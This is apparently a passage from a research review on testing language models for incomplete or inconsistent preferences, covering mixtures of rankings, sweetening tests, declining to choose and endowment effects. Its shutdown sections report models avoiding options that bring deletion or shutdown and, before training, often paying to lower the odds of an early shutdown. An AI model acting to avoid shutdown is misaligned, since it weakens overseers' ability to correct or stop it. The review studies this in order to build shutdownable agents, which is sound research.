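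Zhang and colleagues proved that with two Bradley–Terry components and at least five items, exact choice probabilities determine the components except in rare special cases. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) says this result fills a long-standing gap but notes that many related questions remain open. Chawla and colleagues therefore tested their method on simulated choices with known components. It recovered one, two or three components well and five less accurately. It failed when most of the choices were coin flips, or when there were many components with similar scores.

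### How many components the models needed

The table gives the effective component counts. An asterisk marks fits in which the estimation procedure did not settle properly.

| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
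| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

Having several rankings is not a general feature of language models. One component was enough for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks, including the moral one. It still failed the test for a single ranking on those tasks, so something other than additional rankings must explain its violations. Some items might be noisier than others, or some pairs might be harder to compare.

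The highest counts are also the least certain. DeepSeek's 4.89 on the Moral Machine and OLMo's 4.86 on city populations are close to the maximum of five, so the method may have used all its components to fit a pattern that doesn't come from a mixture.

The factual tasks show that several components need not mean several sets of values. Four of the seven models needed more than one component to compare city populations, although each city has only one population. DeepSeek's trouble was mostly with a few cities. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but two components that together accounted for 41 percent of the choices ranked it third among the 50 cities, and the most common component ranked it 41st. Strong transitivity failed more than twice as often in triples that included Denver as in the average triple. Qwen 2.5 14B had similar trouble with Louisville.

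Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. DeepSeek seems to have persistent but conflicting information about Denver, and the piece that determines its answer varies each time. A single component doesn't show that a model knows the answers. The researchers suggest that models with partial knowledge of half-lives may produce several rankings, while models with almost none may settle on one uninformative ranking.

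### The Moral Machine

Chawla and colleagues interpret the components on value-laden tasks as different systems of value. Their best evidence comes from fitting people's Moral Machine answers in the same way. The largest human component, with 59 percent of the weight, favors saving children and pregnant women. The second, with 26 percent, favors saving law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, at the expense of children and pregnant women. The third, with 15 percent, has no clear interpretation. These weights give an effective count of about 2.6 components.

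Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembles the most common human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68. The model spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. Gemma 3 12B, an earlier, smaller model from the same family, has two main components that resemble neither of the human value systems. The second component spares a pregnant woman but sacrifices a child in a stroller, and both components place executives near the middle. The two models' overall rankings have a correlation of only 0.06.

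The human components are easier to interpret than the models'. Many different people answered the Moral Machine questions, so the components may simply describe different groups of people, as in Condorcet's example. A language model's answers all come from the same network, and a component might represent a moral outlook or confusion about particular items, like DeepSeek's about Denver. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked the components independently, for example by looking for them in the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

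They also report that averages can hide similarities and differences between models. Some components of DeepSeek and GPT-OSS agree even though the models' overall rankings are dissimilar, and some components of Qwen 3.6 and GPT-OSS disagree even though their overall rankings are similar. This is a good reason not to rely on averages alone. But comparing a model that has five components with one that has four gives 20 pairs, and we would expect some to agree and others to disagree by chance.

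### Predicting choices the fit has not seen

A mixture has many more adjustable numbers than a single ranking, so it could fit the data better without describing the language model better. To check for this, Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs in each task into five groups. They fitted the mixture to four groups and predicted the choices in the fifth, holding out each group in turn. They did the same for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and for one with coin flips added.

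The mixture predicted at least as well as both alternatives in most cases. Its advantage was largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine, and there was little or none on jokes and city populations. The researchers attribute the difference to the models having nearly one ranking on those last two tasks, but their own counts don't support this: five of the seven models needed several components for jokes, and four did for cities. A high component count therefore doesn't guarantee that the extra components help predict new choices.

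Where the mixture predicts better, it has only beaten models with one score per item and equal noise. Chawla and colleagues mention, but did not test, two other explanations for cycles. A model may compare items on several dimensions at once, as people may do with Tversky's gambles. The noise may also be correlated, so that when a model overrates one item, it tends to overrate similar items on the same occasion. They acknowledge that their data can't separate correlated noise from a mixture.

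### Why the two studies disagree

A mixture of rankings fitted only 13 of Wasson and colleagues' 60 sets of moral judgments. This seems to contradict the finding that mixtures explain language models better than single rankings do.

Some of the confusion arises because two papers use nearly the same name for different models. Chawla and colleagues use "random utility model" for a model with a single ranking, in which each item has one score and independent noise disturbs it. They reject this model in favor of a mixture of rankings. Wasson and colleagues use "general random utility model" for one in which the scores may vary together in any way. This is a mixture of rankings, because each time the language model chooses, the current scores put the items in some order. They test this mixture and usually find that it fails.

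The disagreement remains once the terms are clear, because Chawla and colleagues' mixture is a special case of the one that Wasson and colleagues tested. Fang and colleagues explain that adding a certain kind of random noise to each item's score, then ranking the items by their totals, produces choices that follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Each Bradley–Terry component is therefore a mixture of rankings. So is a coin flip, because it gives the same result as following a ranking half the time and its reverse the other half. Combining these components gives another mixture of rankings, so the fitted model always satisfies the triangle inequality. If a language model's choices violate the inequality, no number of components can match them exactly.

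A mixture can still predict such a model's choices better than a single ranking can. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 80 percent of the time. These probabilities add up to 2.4, so no mixture matches them. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives 50 percent for each pair, and the best mixture gives 67 percent. The mixture is also wrong, but its squared error is about one fifth as large. Chawla and colleagues showed that mixtures often predict better, but not that the models' choices satisfy the triangle inequality.

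Wasson and colleagues, on the other hand, required an almost exact fit, so even a tiny discrepancy could rule a mixture out.

The experiments also differed in other ways:

- **Models.** Chawla and colleagues studied fairly small open-weight models. Wasson and colleagues studied five widely used ones, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and no model appears in both papers.
- **Sampling.** Chawla and colleagues collected complete answers, and some of their models reasoned first. A model that reasons might follow one line of thought on one occasion and another on the next, which could produce something like a random draw between rankings. Wasson and colleagues read the first-token probabilities of models that did not reason.
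- **Pooling.** Chawla and colleagues fitted their components to answers pooled across four wordings and both orders. Two of the four wordings also gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian. If the role changes the model's ranking, the pooled answers will look like a mixture even if the model has one stable ranking for each wording. Wasson and colleagues analyzed each order separately and used one wording.

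Pooling could explain much of the disagreement. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's judgments over all 12 sets, a mixture fitted four of their five models.

A more direct comparison would test the triangle inequality on Chawla and colleagues' data, taking each wording separately, averaging the two orders, and allowing for sampling error. A mixture would be a serious explanation of the choices if they satisfied the inequality. If they clearly violated it, the fitted components would be at best a useful approximation.

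### How a mixture differs from a veto committee

A mixture and a veto committee both contain several complete rankings. A mixture draws one ranking and follows it alone, while a committee makes a change only if every member accepts it, so disagreement leaves things as they are.

The difference affects whether a trader can exploit them. Suppose one member prefers pepperoni pizza, the other prefers mushroom, and each would pay a penny for its favorite. The committee has a pepperoni pizza and refuses to swap it for a mushroom one. A mixture that uses each ranking half the time will pay a penny for the swap half the time. If the trader then offers to swap back for another penny, the mixture will accept half the time. In one run out of four, switching between two consistent rankings leaves it with its original pizza and two pennies less.

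The number of components in a mixture is therefore weak evidence about the size of a committee. That number depends on how often each ranking decides the choice, while every committee member has a full veto, however unusual its ranking. The size of the smallest committee that can represent an agent depends only on the order dimension of the agent's preferences and gaps.

In a forced choice, however, a mixture and a committee can look identical. Let A be a Fabergé egg, A+ the egg plus a dollar, and B a wedding album. From best to worst, one ranking is A+, A, B and the other is B, A+, A. Suppose the mixture uses each ranking half the time, while the committee has one member with each ranking and flips a coin when its members disagree and it has to choose.

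| | A+ over A | A over B | A+ over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ranking | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second ranking | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixture | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Committee with a coin | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The committee has a preferential gap between the album and the egg, with or without an added dollar. The mixture has no gaps at any moment, but adding a dollar to the egg still doesn't change how often the mixture picks it over the album. More forced-choice questions about these items would not distinguish the committee from the mixture.

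Some of the components that Chawla and colleagues found could therefore come from gaps. Their formula gives each component the same chance of choosing at random on every pair, so a single component can't represent a model that chooses at random only between certain items. The fit would need extra components to reproduce those choices.

The reverse mistake is also possible. DeepSeek sometimes ranks Denver near the top and sometimes near the bottom, so replacing a medium-sized rival with a somewhat larger one should rarely change whether it chooses Denver. In a sweetening test, that would look like a gap in its preferences, but it would be odd to say that DeepSeek finds the two populations incomparable.

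With more items, forced choices can sometimes rule out a mixture of rankings. The agent from the earlier example prefers one pizza to another only if the first has all the second's toppings and at least one more. Suppose the toppings are pepperoni, mushroom and olives, and the agent flips a coin whenever it has no preference. It will then choose a pizza with one topping over a pizza with the other two half the time. There are three such pairs, so the probabilities of choosing the one-topping pizza add up to 1.5. But a ranking that respects the agent's preferences can place at most one of the one-topping pizzas above the pizza with the other two toppings, so in a mixture of such rankings these probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

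Even this test works only if the agent settles its gaps with a fair coin. If it chose the single-topping pizza a third of the time in each of the three pairs, the three probabilities would add up to 1, and a mixture of rankings could produce the same choices. A more reliable way to tell a mixture from a gap is to let the model decline to choose, or to give it one of the options and see whether it will trade.

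## Testing a model's choices for incompleteness

To run the sweetening test on a language model, researchers need a measurable sign that the model prefers neither of two options, such as picking each one half the time. They can also let the model decline to choose, which is easier to set up but harder to interpret.

### The sweetening test as a procedure

The test has four steps.

1. Find two options of different kinds, A and B, that the model picks about equally often across several wordings and both orders.
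2. Improve A slightly to make A+, and check that the model picks A+ over A about 95 percent of the time.
3. Offer the model A+ or B.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with an improved B.

If the model has a single ranking with independent Bradley–Terry noise, A+ scores about 2.94 (ln(0.95/0.05)) higher than both A and B, so the model should pick A+ over B 95 percent of the time. If the model instead has a preferential gap between A+ and B and chooses between them at random, it will pick A+ 50 percent of the time.

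A and B don't have to be matched exactly. If the model picks A over B only 45 percent of the time, a single ranking still predicts that it will pick A+ over B 94 percent of the time. The test also needs little data. With 20 independent answers per run, the model with a single ranking would pick A+ fewer than 15 times in about one run out of 3,000, and the coin flipper would pick it at least 15 times in about one run out of 50.

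Step 2 guards against a constant position bias. A bias strong enough to hide the difference between A+ and B would also hide the equal difference between A+ and A. Step 4 guards against independent noise that is much larger for B than for A. Such noise would make an improved B hard to tell from the original B.

### Improvements that are too easy to spot

A model can choose an egg and a dollar over the same egg alone without valuing the egg accurately, because any error about the egg affects both options equally. When it compares the egg with the album, the errors no longer cancel. A model with a complete ranking could therefore take the extra dollar every time and still pick the egg and a dollar over the album only about half the time. Adding the dollar to the album instead doesn't expose the problem, because the album with a dollar is just as easy to compare with the album alone.

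Researchers can deal with this by trying sweeteners of several sizes. The table shows how often three imaginary models would pick the sweetened egg over the album. The first has independent noise, and each dollar adds 2.94 to its log-odds. The second also has a single ranking, but its error in comparing eggs with albums has a standard deviation of $100. The third has a gap that extends $150 in each direction, and inside the gap it picks either option with equal probability.

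| Added to the egg | Independent noise | Hard comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| $10 | 100% | 54% | 50% |
| $50 | 100% | 69% | 50% |
| $100 | 100% | 84% | 50% |
| $200 | 100% | 98% | 100% |

A one-dollar sweetener can't distinguish the second model from the third. As the sweetener grows, the second model picks the sweetened option steadily more often, while the third model's rate stays flat and then jumps. The amounts have to be close enough together to show the flat stretch. The three that Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o in place of a car were too far apart.

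A plateau is strong evidence against a single ranking with ordinary noise, but it doesn't prove that a gap exists, because a mixture of two rankings can also produce a plateau. For example, a model that values the egg at $150 more than the album half the time, and $150 less the other half, would match the last column. A slope doesn't rule out a gap either, since a gap whose edges shift from one occasion to the next could produce one.

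### Whether choices can identify a gap

Researchers don't seem to have published this full procedure for an ordinary language model. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) reviews studies that treat language models as decision-makers and finds that the economic ones assume every pair of options is either ranked or tied. The studies of moral dilemmas don't separate preference gaps from ties or uncertainty.

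Wang also doubts that choices alone could reveal a gap. A model might be evenly split between two options because it has a gap, because it regards them as equal, or because it is unsure. Measuring the entropy of its answers, as one proposal suggests, would not distinguish these cases, since entropy is high whenever the probabilities are evenly spread. This objection holds for a single pair of options, but the sweetening test compares several pairs, and Wang accepts it as the traditional sign that two options are incommensurable (neither is better, and they aren't equal). The test separates gaps from ties well but is less reliable at separating gaps from uncertainty, as the hard comparison in the table shows.

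Wang also objects that a language model choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona is predicting what a decision-maker would write, not choosing a vacation for itself, so any apparent gap in its preferences may belong to the character it is playing. This objection applies equally to tests for rankings and cycles. It matters if we want to know what a model really values, but less if we want to know whether a trader could exploit its choices.

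### A gap that looks like a cycle

When a model settles its preferential gaps by coin flip, its choices fail weak stochastic transitivity, as in the earlier example of the egg and the album. Repeating each question would help if the failure came from noise around a single ranking, but it doesn't help here. However many answers researchers collect, a majority for A over B is as likely as the reverse, and the same is true of B and A+. About a quarter of the time, the majority choices will be A over B, B over A+ and A+ over A. These cycles all run in the same direction, so researchers can also mistake them for a systematic intransitivity like the one Tversky looked for. They can identify the coin flips by checking whether two of the three choice probabilities stay close to one half.

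*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes the same problem for people whose choices train AI systems. A person who has to choose between incomparable options may choose differently the next time, and so appear irrational. Her answers can also violate *negative transitivity*, which requires that if she prefers X to Y, then for any third option Z she prefers X to Z or Z to Y. Someone who prefers the egg with a dollar to the plain egg, but can't compare either with the album, violates this condition even though her preferences contain no cycle.

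### Raising a cost step by step

One experiment, reported in *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025), varied the size of a penalty in small steps, though to look for trade-offs rather than gaps in preferences. It tested whether language models have coherent preferences about what happens to them. The researchers told eight models to maximize their points in a game where picking 1, 2 or 3 scored that many points. Picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as deletion, shutdown or less computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. Another version had no penalty, but picking 2 earned the model free time. The researchers collected 50 answers at each level.

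A model that weighs points against penalties should pick 3 less often as the penalty grows. Of the 48 combinations of model and penalty or reward, 23 showed a statistically significant change. Mikaelson and colleagues counted only five as coherent trade-offs and found no trade-off in 26.

The five coherent cases differed a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro gradually stopped picking 3 as restrictions on its capabilities became more severe, and reached even odds at about level 5. Claude Opus 4.1 picked 3 when the deletion level was 0 and avoided it at every higher level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept picking 3 until the deletion level passed 4.

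Five is probably an undercount of the models that made trade-offs, because the researchers required choice rates to move in one direction without reversing. If a model's true rates at two neighboring levels are 60 and 50 percent, samples of 50 answers per level will show a reversal about 13 percent of the time, and each series has ten steps where a reversal could occur. GPT-4o's response to deletion ranged from 0 to 100 percent, but the researchers classed it as weak because the pattern was irregular.

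The 26 cases with no trade-off aren't evidence of gaps either. A model that picks 3 at every level may rank the instruction to maximize points above everything else, which is a complete ranking. If the model had a gap and settled it by coin flip, its choices would stay near even odds across a range of levels.

Some responses seem to depend more on the word "shutdown" than on the level of the threat. According to the curve Mikaelson and colleagues fitted, GPT-4o would pick 3 only about 10 percent of the time in the shutdown version even at level 0, where there is no threat of shutdown. Anyone adapting this experiment into a sweetening test should therefore first check that the model prefers a mild penalty to a severe one when the points are equal.

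### Letting the model decline

A more direct approach is to let the model answer that it has no preference. Benavoli and colleagues show that leaving this answer out produces errors. Suppose a chooser can't tell two options apart when their values differ by less than σ, and the noise in each value has a standard deviation of σ. If the difference is just below σ, a chooser who must pick will pick the worse option about 24 percent of the time. A chooser who could decline would do so, which would keep these errors out of the data.

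*Mind the Gap* asked 24 models two kinds of questions and let them decline to choose. Some were abstract comparisons between 16 values, such as whether privacy or truthfulness should take priority. The others were 3,000 detailed dilemmas in which an AI system has to choose between two actions that reflect different values. The paper counted "equal" and "depends" (which also covered "cannot decide") as neutral answers.

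On the abstract comparisons, the models gave neutral answers, declining to rank the values, between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. A forced choice would still have produced a ranking for every model.

The researchers then ranked the 16 values by each model's abstract answers and again by its choices in the dilemmas, leaving out neutral answers. They compared the two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

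| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May decline | Forced | generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May decline | May decline | near zero or negative for many models |

The increase in the second row suggests that many of a model's forced answers reveal little about its preferences. When the model can decline to answer, the comparisons it still makes better predict its choices in the dilemmas. But the uninformative answers could come from gaps in its preferences, ties or weak preferences, since leaving out any of these would improve the predictions.

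A model that declines 98 percent of the dilemmas leaves only 60 from which to rank 16 values, so its ranking will be mostly due to chance. The decrease in the third row therefore doesn't show that the models' values contradict their choices. The researchers conclude that the few choices such a model makes are an unreliable summary of what it does.

They also told the models to follow their own stated rankings in the dilemmas. This seldom brought the choices closer to the rankings, and it made the match worse for the Claude models. Perhaps the rankings never described how the models choose, but long instructions with 16 priorities may also be hard to follow.

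### Why a model might answer "depends"

A gap is only one possible reason for a neutral answer. The model may regard the options as equal, which is the natural reading when it answers "equal", as Gemma 3 4B did about 70 percent of the time. It may need more information, since privacy might matter more than truthfulness in a clinic and less in a courtroom. Or it may have learned in training to avoid taking sides.

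The dilemmas each describe a particular situation, so they provide some evidence about whether models give neutral answers because they lack context. Models in the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 families mostly chose an action. But some small Mistral models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, so a lack of context probably does not fully explain those answers.

The layout of the questions may also have affected the answers. In every abstract comparison, "equal" was option C and "depends" was option D. The researchers swapped the order of the two values but kept the neutral answers in place, so a bias toward the last option would have looked like indecision.

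Researchers could separate the explanations by combining the neutral answers with other changes to the question.

| Reason for declining | After a slight improvement to one option | After adding details | When one option is the other plus a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | chooses | declines | chooses |
| Missing information | declines | chooses | chooses |
| Trained caution | declines | declines | declines |
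| Gap | declines | declines | chooses |

These predictions are idealized. Added details could break a tie, for example, and a cautious model might still accept an obvious bonus. Wang raises the further difficulty that, without careful thought, even people can't reliably tell incommensurable options from equal ones or from ones they are unsure about. A language model that learned from human writing may use these terms just as loosely.

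We can check whether models recognize incomparable options by giving them problems with known answers. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open-weight model OSS-120B information about someone's preferences and asked what followed from it. This tests reasoning about another person's preferences, not the model's own.

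In one task, four models were given a person's ranking of single items and had to compare two bundles. If the person ranks a over b over c over d, the ranking doesn't determine whether they prefer {a, d} or {b, c}, because {a, d} contains both the best item and the worst. All four models almost always picked the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle had 20. They seldom mentioned that they were assuming the best item decides the preference.

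If a model used such a rule to fill gaps in its preferences, a forced choice would not reveal the gaps. The model would pick {a, d} every time, even if we added a few more items to the other bundle, just as it would if it had a strong preference for the best item.

In another task, the models got a list of comparisons and had to decide whether they implied that one item was preferred to another. Claude and Gemini often gave a definite answer when nothing in the list connected the two items. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B made the opposite mistake and called items incomparable when a longer chain of comparisons connected them.

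Offering the answer "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini recognize unanswerable questions, but it also led Claude to pick that answer when the list contained enough information to decide. A neutrality rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the same model declines when it has a clear reason to choose.

### Agents with known gaps

A test for gaps is more credible if it works on a positive control, an agent known to have a gap. Wang describes a way to build such an agent as a veto committee of several reward models, which give slightly different weights to the same goals and must agree unanimously. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for price and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 5 and 8. One reward model gives price a weight of 0.45 and architecture 0.55, and the other reverses these weights.

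| | Lisbon | Barcelona |
|---|---|---|
| Price weight 0.45 | 6.35 | 6.65 |
| Price weight 0.55 | 6.65 | 6.35 |

The two will disagree until something adds more than 0.3 to one city's score, so a sweetening test on this agent should show a plateau that extends 0.3 in each direction. Wang proposes the design as a concept and does not test it.

Agents trained to have gaps in their preferences can also serve as controls. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced the reward for varying how long the agent lives, which Cullen and colleagues later used. The paper's measure of neutrality is the entropy −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length of life. An even split between two lengths scores 1, and a 90–10 split scores 0.47. Agents trained with the reward for varying length averaged 0.99, and agents trained only to collect coins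 averaged 0.20.

Thornley and colleagues say that an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. By this definition, a tie also counts as a lack of preference. The agent's choices suggest incomplete preferences because it chooses randomly between trajectory lengths but reliably takes the better coin within each length.

In a further experiment, the researchers varied the value of one of two coins from 0.01 to 100, kept the other at 1, and stopped adjusting the reward for the difference. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, so the agents chose each length at least 11 percent of the time. This resembles a sweetening test, but they trained new agents for each value, so it shows how well the training works when the rewards are uneven. It also shows that training can produce an agent that chooses between lengths at random but with unequal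 probabilities. A sweetening test should therefore look for a range of values over which the choice probabilities stay flat, even if they aren't 50–50. An agent that chooses 70–30 between options when it prefers neither may not pick any pair of options equally often.

Training agents to have preference gaps may reduce their performance. Thornley and colleagues' agents collected 90 percent of the coins available in runs of the length they chose, compared with 94 percent for ordinary agents, and learned about as quickly. The researchers consider this loss small. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. The 90 percent figure doesn't settle the disagreement, because it leaves out the larger coins that an agent gives up when it chooses a short run.

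Experiments with language models match the sweetening test more closely, because the same trained model faces many different amounts. In the first version of their experiment, Cullen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and gave it 1,000 new questions in which the longer life always offered a coin worth 1 to 25 points more. The model picked the best short option 564 times and the best long option 436 times, and never picked anything worse. A model trained only to collect coins always picked the long option.

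Neutrality averaged 0.97 per question, about what a constant 39–61 split would give. If the model's chance of picking the long option had risen steadily from 50 percent at a difference of 1 to 95 percent at 25, the average would have been about 0.84. The choices therefore look much more like a constant split than a steady rise.

The model might still have learned only that, for this kind of question, it should find the best option of each length and choose between them at random. In a later version, Cullen and colleagues therefore tested whether fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B would accept lower scores to change when they were shut down. In one question, the model is writing a speech and has a 60 percent chance of an early shutdown. The speech will score 4 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late. The model can reduce the chance of an early shutdown to 30 percent, but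 the effort lowers both scores by 1.

Changing the odds raises the expected score from 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6 to 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5, so a model that maximizes expected score would do it. A model that has a gap between early and late shutdown and meets the further conditions in Thornley's proposal would refuse, because changing the odds lowers the score in both cases.

| | Chance of paying, before training | After training |
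|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 23% |

After training, each model was more likely to pay than not in less than 1 percent of the questions. This is also some evidence against an even mixture of two rankings, one that always favors a longer life and one that always favors a shorter one, because a model with that mixture would pay about half the time.

Control questions gave a clearer result for Qwen than for Llama. Qwen tended to change the odds when doing so raised its score whether shutdown came early or late, split about evenly when it didn't affect the scores, and tended to refuse when it lowered them. Llama was reluctant to change the odds even when doing so would have raised its score in both cases. It may have learned to avoid any action that affects shutdown, which is different from having no preference about when shutdown happens.

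## Testing whether a model keeps what it has

A veto committee and a mixture of rankings can make the same forced choices, but they behave differently once they own one of the options. When its members disagree about which of two options is better, a veto committee keeps the one it has. For the same reason, it asks more to sell an option than it would pay to buy it. Researchers can test both predictions by telling a language model which option it owns.

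### The swap test

The simplest version has three steps.

1. Tell the model that it owns A, and offer to swap A for B.
2. In a new conversation, tell it that it owns B, and offer to swap B for A.
3. Repeat the offers with slightly improved versions, A+ and B+. As a control, also offer A+ to a model that owns A.

| Chooser | Has A, offered B | Has B, offered A | Has A, offered B+ | Has A, offered A+ |
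|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto committee with a gap | keeps | keeps | keeps | swaps |
| Indifferent | either | either | swaps | swaps |
| Even mixture of two opposed rankings | swaps half the time | swaps half the time | swaps half the time | swaps |
| Refuses all trades | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Accepts all trades | swaps | swaps | swaps | swaps |

The last column matters because a model may refuse swaps out of general caution, and in the first three columns that would look like a gap. Offering A− to a model that has A would also identify models that accept any swap.

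*LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025) describes an exchange experiment of this kind. A model plays a member of the Aché, an indigenous people of Paraguay, receives one of two items, and answers whether it would trade that item for the other. The experiment is meant to imitate a human population, so a refusal would mostly reflect the model's prediction of how an Aché person would behave.

### Why the selling price should be higher

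Suppose a committee has two members, one who values a mug at $3 and one who values it at $7, and a dollar is worth the same to both. If someone offers them a mug for $5, the first member vetoes the purchase. If they already have the mug and someone offers $5 for it, the second member vetoes the sale. The committee therefore pays at most $3 for the mug and sells it for no less than $7.

An agent with a single ranking would have the same price for buying a mug as for selling it, apart from noise and any effect of being slightly richer or poorer. An agent that switches between rankings, valuing the mug at $3 half the time and $7 the other half, would average $5 whether it was buying or selling.

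People usually behave more like the committee, a pattern called the *endowment effect*. In a 1990 experiment, people who had just received a mug asked about $7 for it on average, while people without one would pay about $3. Chapman, Dean and colleagues found the same effect for lotteries in surveys of 4,000 American adults, reported in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (2023). However, a high selling price doesn't prove that someone has a gap. Many economists attribute the effect to *loss aversion*, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and some people ask high and bid low out of habit.

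The opposite pattern is dangerous. The table shows what happens if a trader sells a mug at the highest price the chooser will pay and then buys it back at the lowest price the chooser will accept.

| | Committee | Chooser with reversed prices |
|---|---|---|
| Pays at most | $3 | $8 |
| Sells for at least | $7 | $5 |
| Trader's result per round | loses $4 | gains $3 |

If the second chooser starts with $100 and no mug, it has $70 and no mug after ten rounds. A veto committee can't have prices like these, because the lowest value any member puts on the mug can't be above the highest. With reversed prices, the chooser's preferences form a cycle, because it prefers the mug to $8, $8 to $5, and $5 to the mug.

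### Models that sell for less than they would pay

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found reversed prices in every model they tested for the endowment effect: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B. The items were cheap, ordinary goods such as a plain white mug, a spiral notebook, a USB drive, a travel umbrella and a raffle ticket. They asked the model either for the minimum price it would accept for an item it had just been given, or for the maximum it would pay for an item it didn't own.

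The researchers also tried to give the models emotions, either by describing a feeling in the prompt or by adding a pattern to the models' internal activity. Qwen3-4B's average selling price stayed below its buying price in every condition.

| Qwen3-4B | Sells for | Buys for | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $5.17 | $7.89 | −$2.72 |
| Sadness, by prompt | $4.45 | $7.44 | −$2.99 |
| Disgust, by prompt | $3.18 | $4.82 | −$1.64 |
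| Sadness, by internal activity | $5.21 | $9.95 | −$4.74 |
| Disgust, by internal activity | $4.12 | $10.14 | −$6.02 |

These are averages over the same items, so at least one item must have a selling price below its buying price. If the model honored both prices, a trader who knew which item it was could repeatedly buy it from the model and sell it back at a profit.

Tak and colleagues suspected that the model took selling to mean getting rid of something unwanted. In the neutral condition, the selling price was $3.84 when they told the model that the owner wanted to get rid of the item, and $4.13 when they told it that the item was an unexpected gift that somebody else wanted to buy. Both prices were lower than the original $5.17, so that interpretation of selling explains at most part of the reversal.

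The researchers also suggest that models trained to be helpful tend to name fair prices. But a fair price would be the same for buyer and seller. To produce a reversal, the model would have to be generous in both roles, charging too little and paying too much. The reversal may instead come from the wording, with "minimum" lowering the price the model names and "maximum" raising it. Researchers could test this by naming the price themselves. If Qwen3-4B agreed both to buy a mug for $6.50 and to sell it for $6.49, the reversal would be more than an effect of those two words.

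The result may not extend to the strongest models. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that models' answers to preference questions become more like people's as the models become larger or more advanced. If that holds for prices too, larger models should set higher selling prices.

### Preferring the status quo or preferring change

An earlier and much broader survey, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), found no such strong reversal. It gave 20 models 30,000 tests for 30 biases, all involving business decisions. For the endowment effect, the models chose a minimum selling price and a maximum buying price from an 11-point percentage scale. The score was the selling price minus the buying price, divided by the larger of the two, so selling at 60 and buying at 40 would score 0.33. On this scale,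 Qwen3-4B's neutral prices would score about −0.34. Only two of the 30 biases had strongly negative average scores across the 20 models, and the endowment effect was not one of them.

One of the two was *status quo bias*, the tendency to favor whatever is already in place. The researchers described two options and labeled one as the status quo, then moved the label to the other. A chooser with a firm preference picks the same option both times, while a committee with a gap in its preferences picks whichever has the label. On average, the models leaned toward the option without the label.

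This is the opposite of what a committee would do, and a model that acted on it could swap A for B and B for A indefinitely, paying a fee each time. But in the tests, the model plays a manager, and a manager who is asked whether to change something may reasonably infer that there is a reason to change it. A trader's offer to swap one mug for another would not support that inference.

Newer work hasn't settled whether the preference for change persists. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reused the survey's questions on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, but its main measure combines status quo bias with other biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number and honoring sunk costs. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep et al., 2026) tested leading models with four kinds of nudge, including defaults, which are options that take effect unless the chooser changes them.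 The models often responded very differently from people. A default is close to a status quo, but it can also look like a recommendation, so sticking with one is weak evidence of a gap.

### Whether prices agree with swaps

Prices are useful for finding gaps only if a model's valuations are reasonably stable. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred how much models would pay for hotel features from their choices between rooms, and found that rephrasing the question changed the amounts considerably. To be evidence of a gap, a difference between buying and selling prices therefore has to be larger than the differences rewording produces.

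Models also differ widely. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) looked for the payment at which a model would accept an inconvenience half the time. For a painful stimulus at half the tolerable level, Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude began to accept at €1 to €5 and GPT-4o at almost €150, while Mixtral refused every offer up to €1,000. These are selling prices for comfort. To look for a gap between selling and buying prices, researchers would also need to ask how much each model would pay to avoid the same pain.

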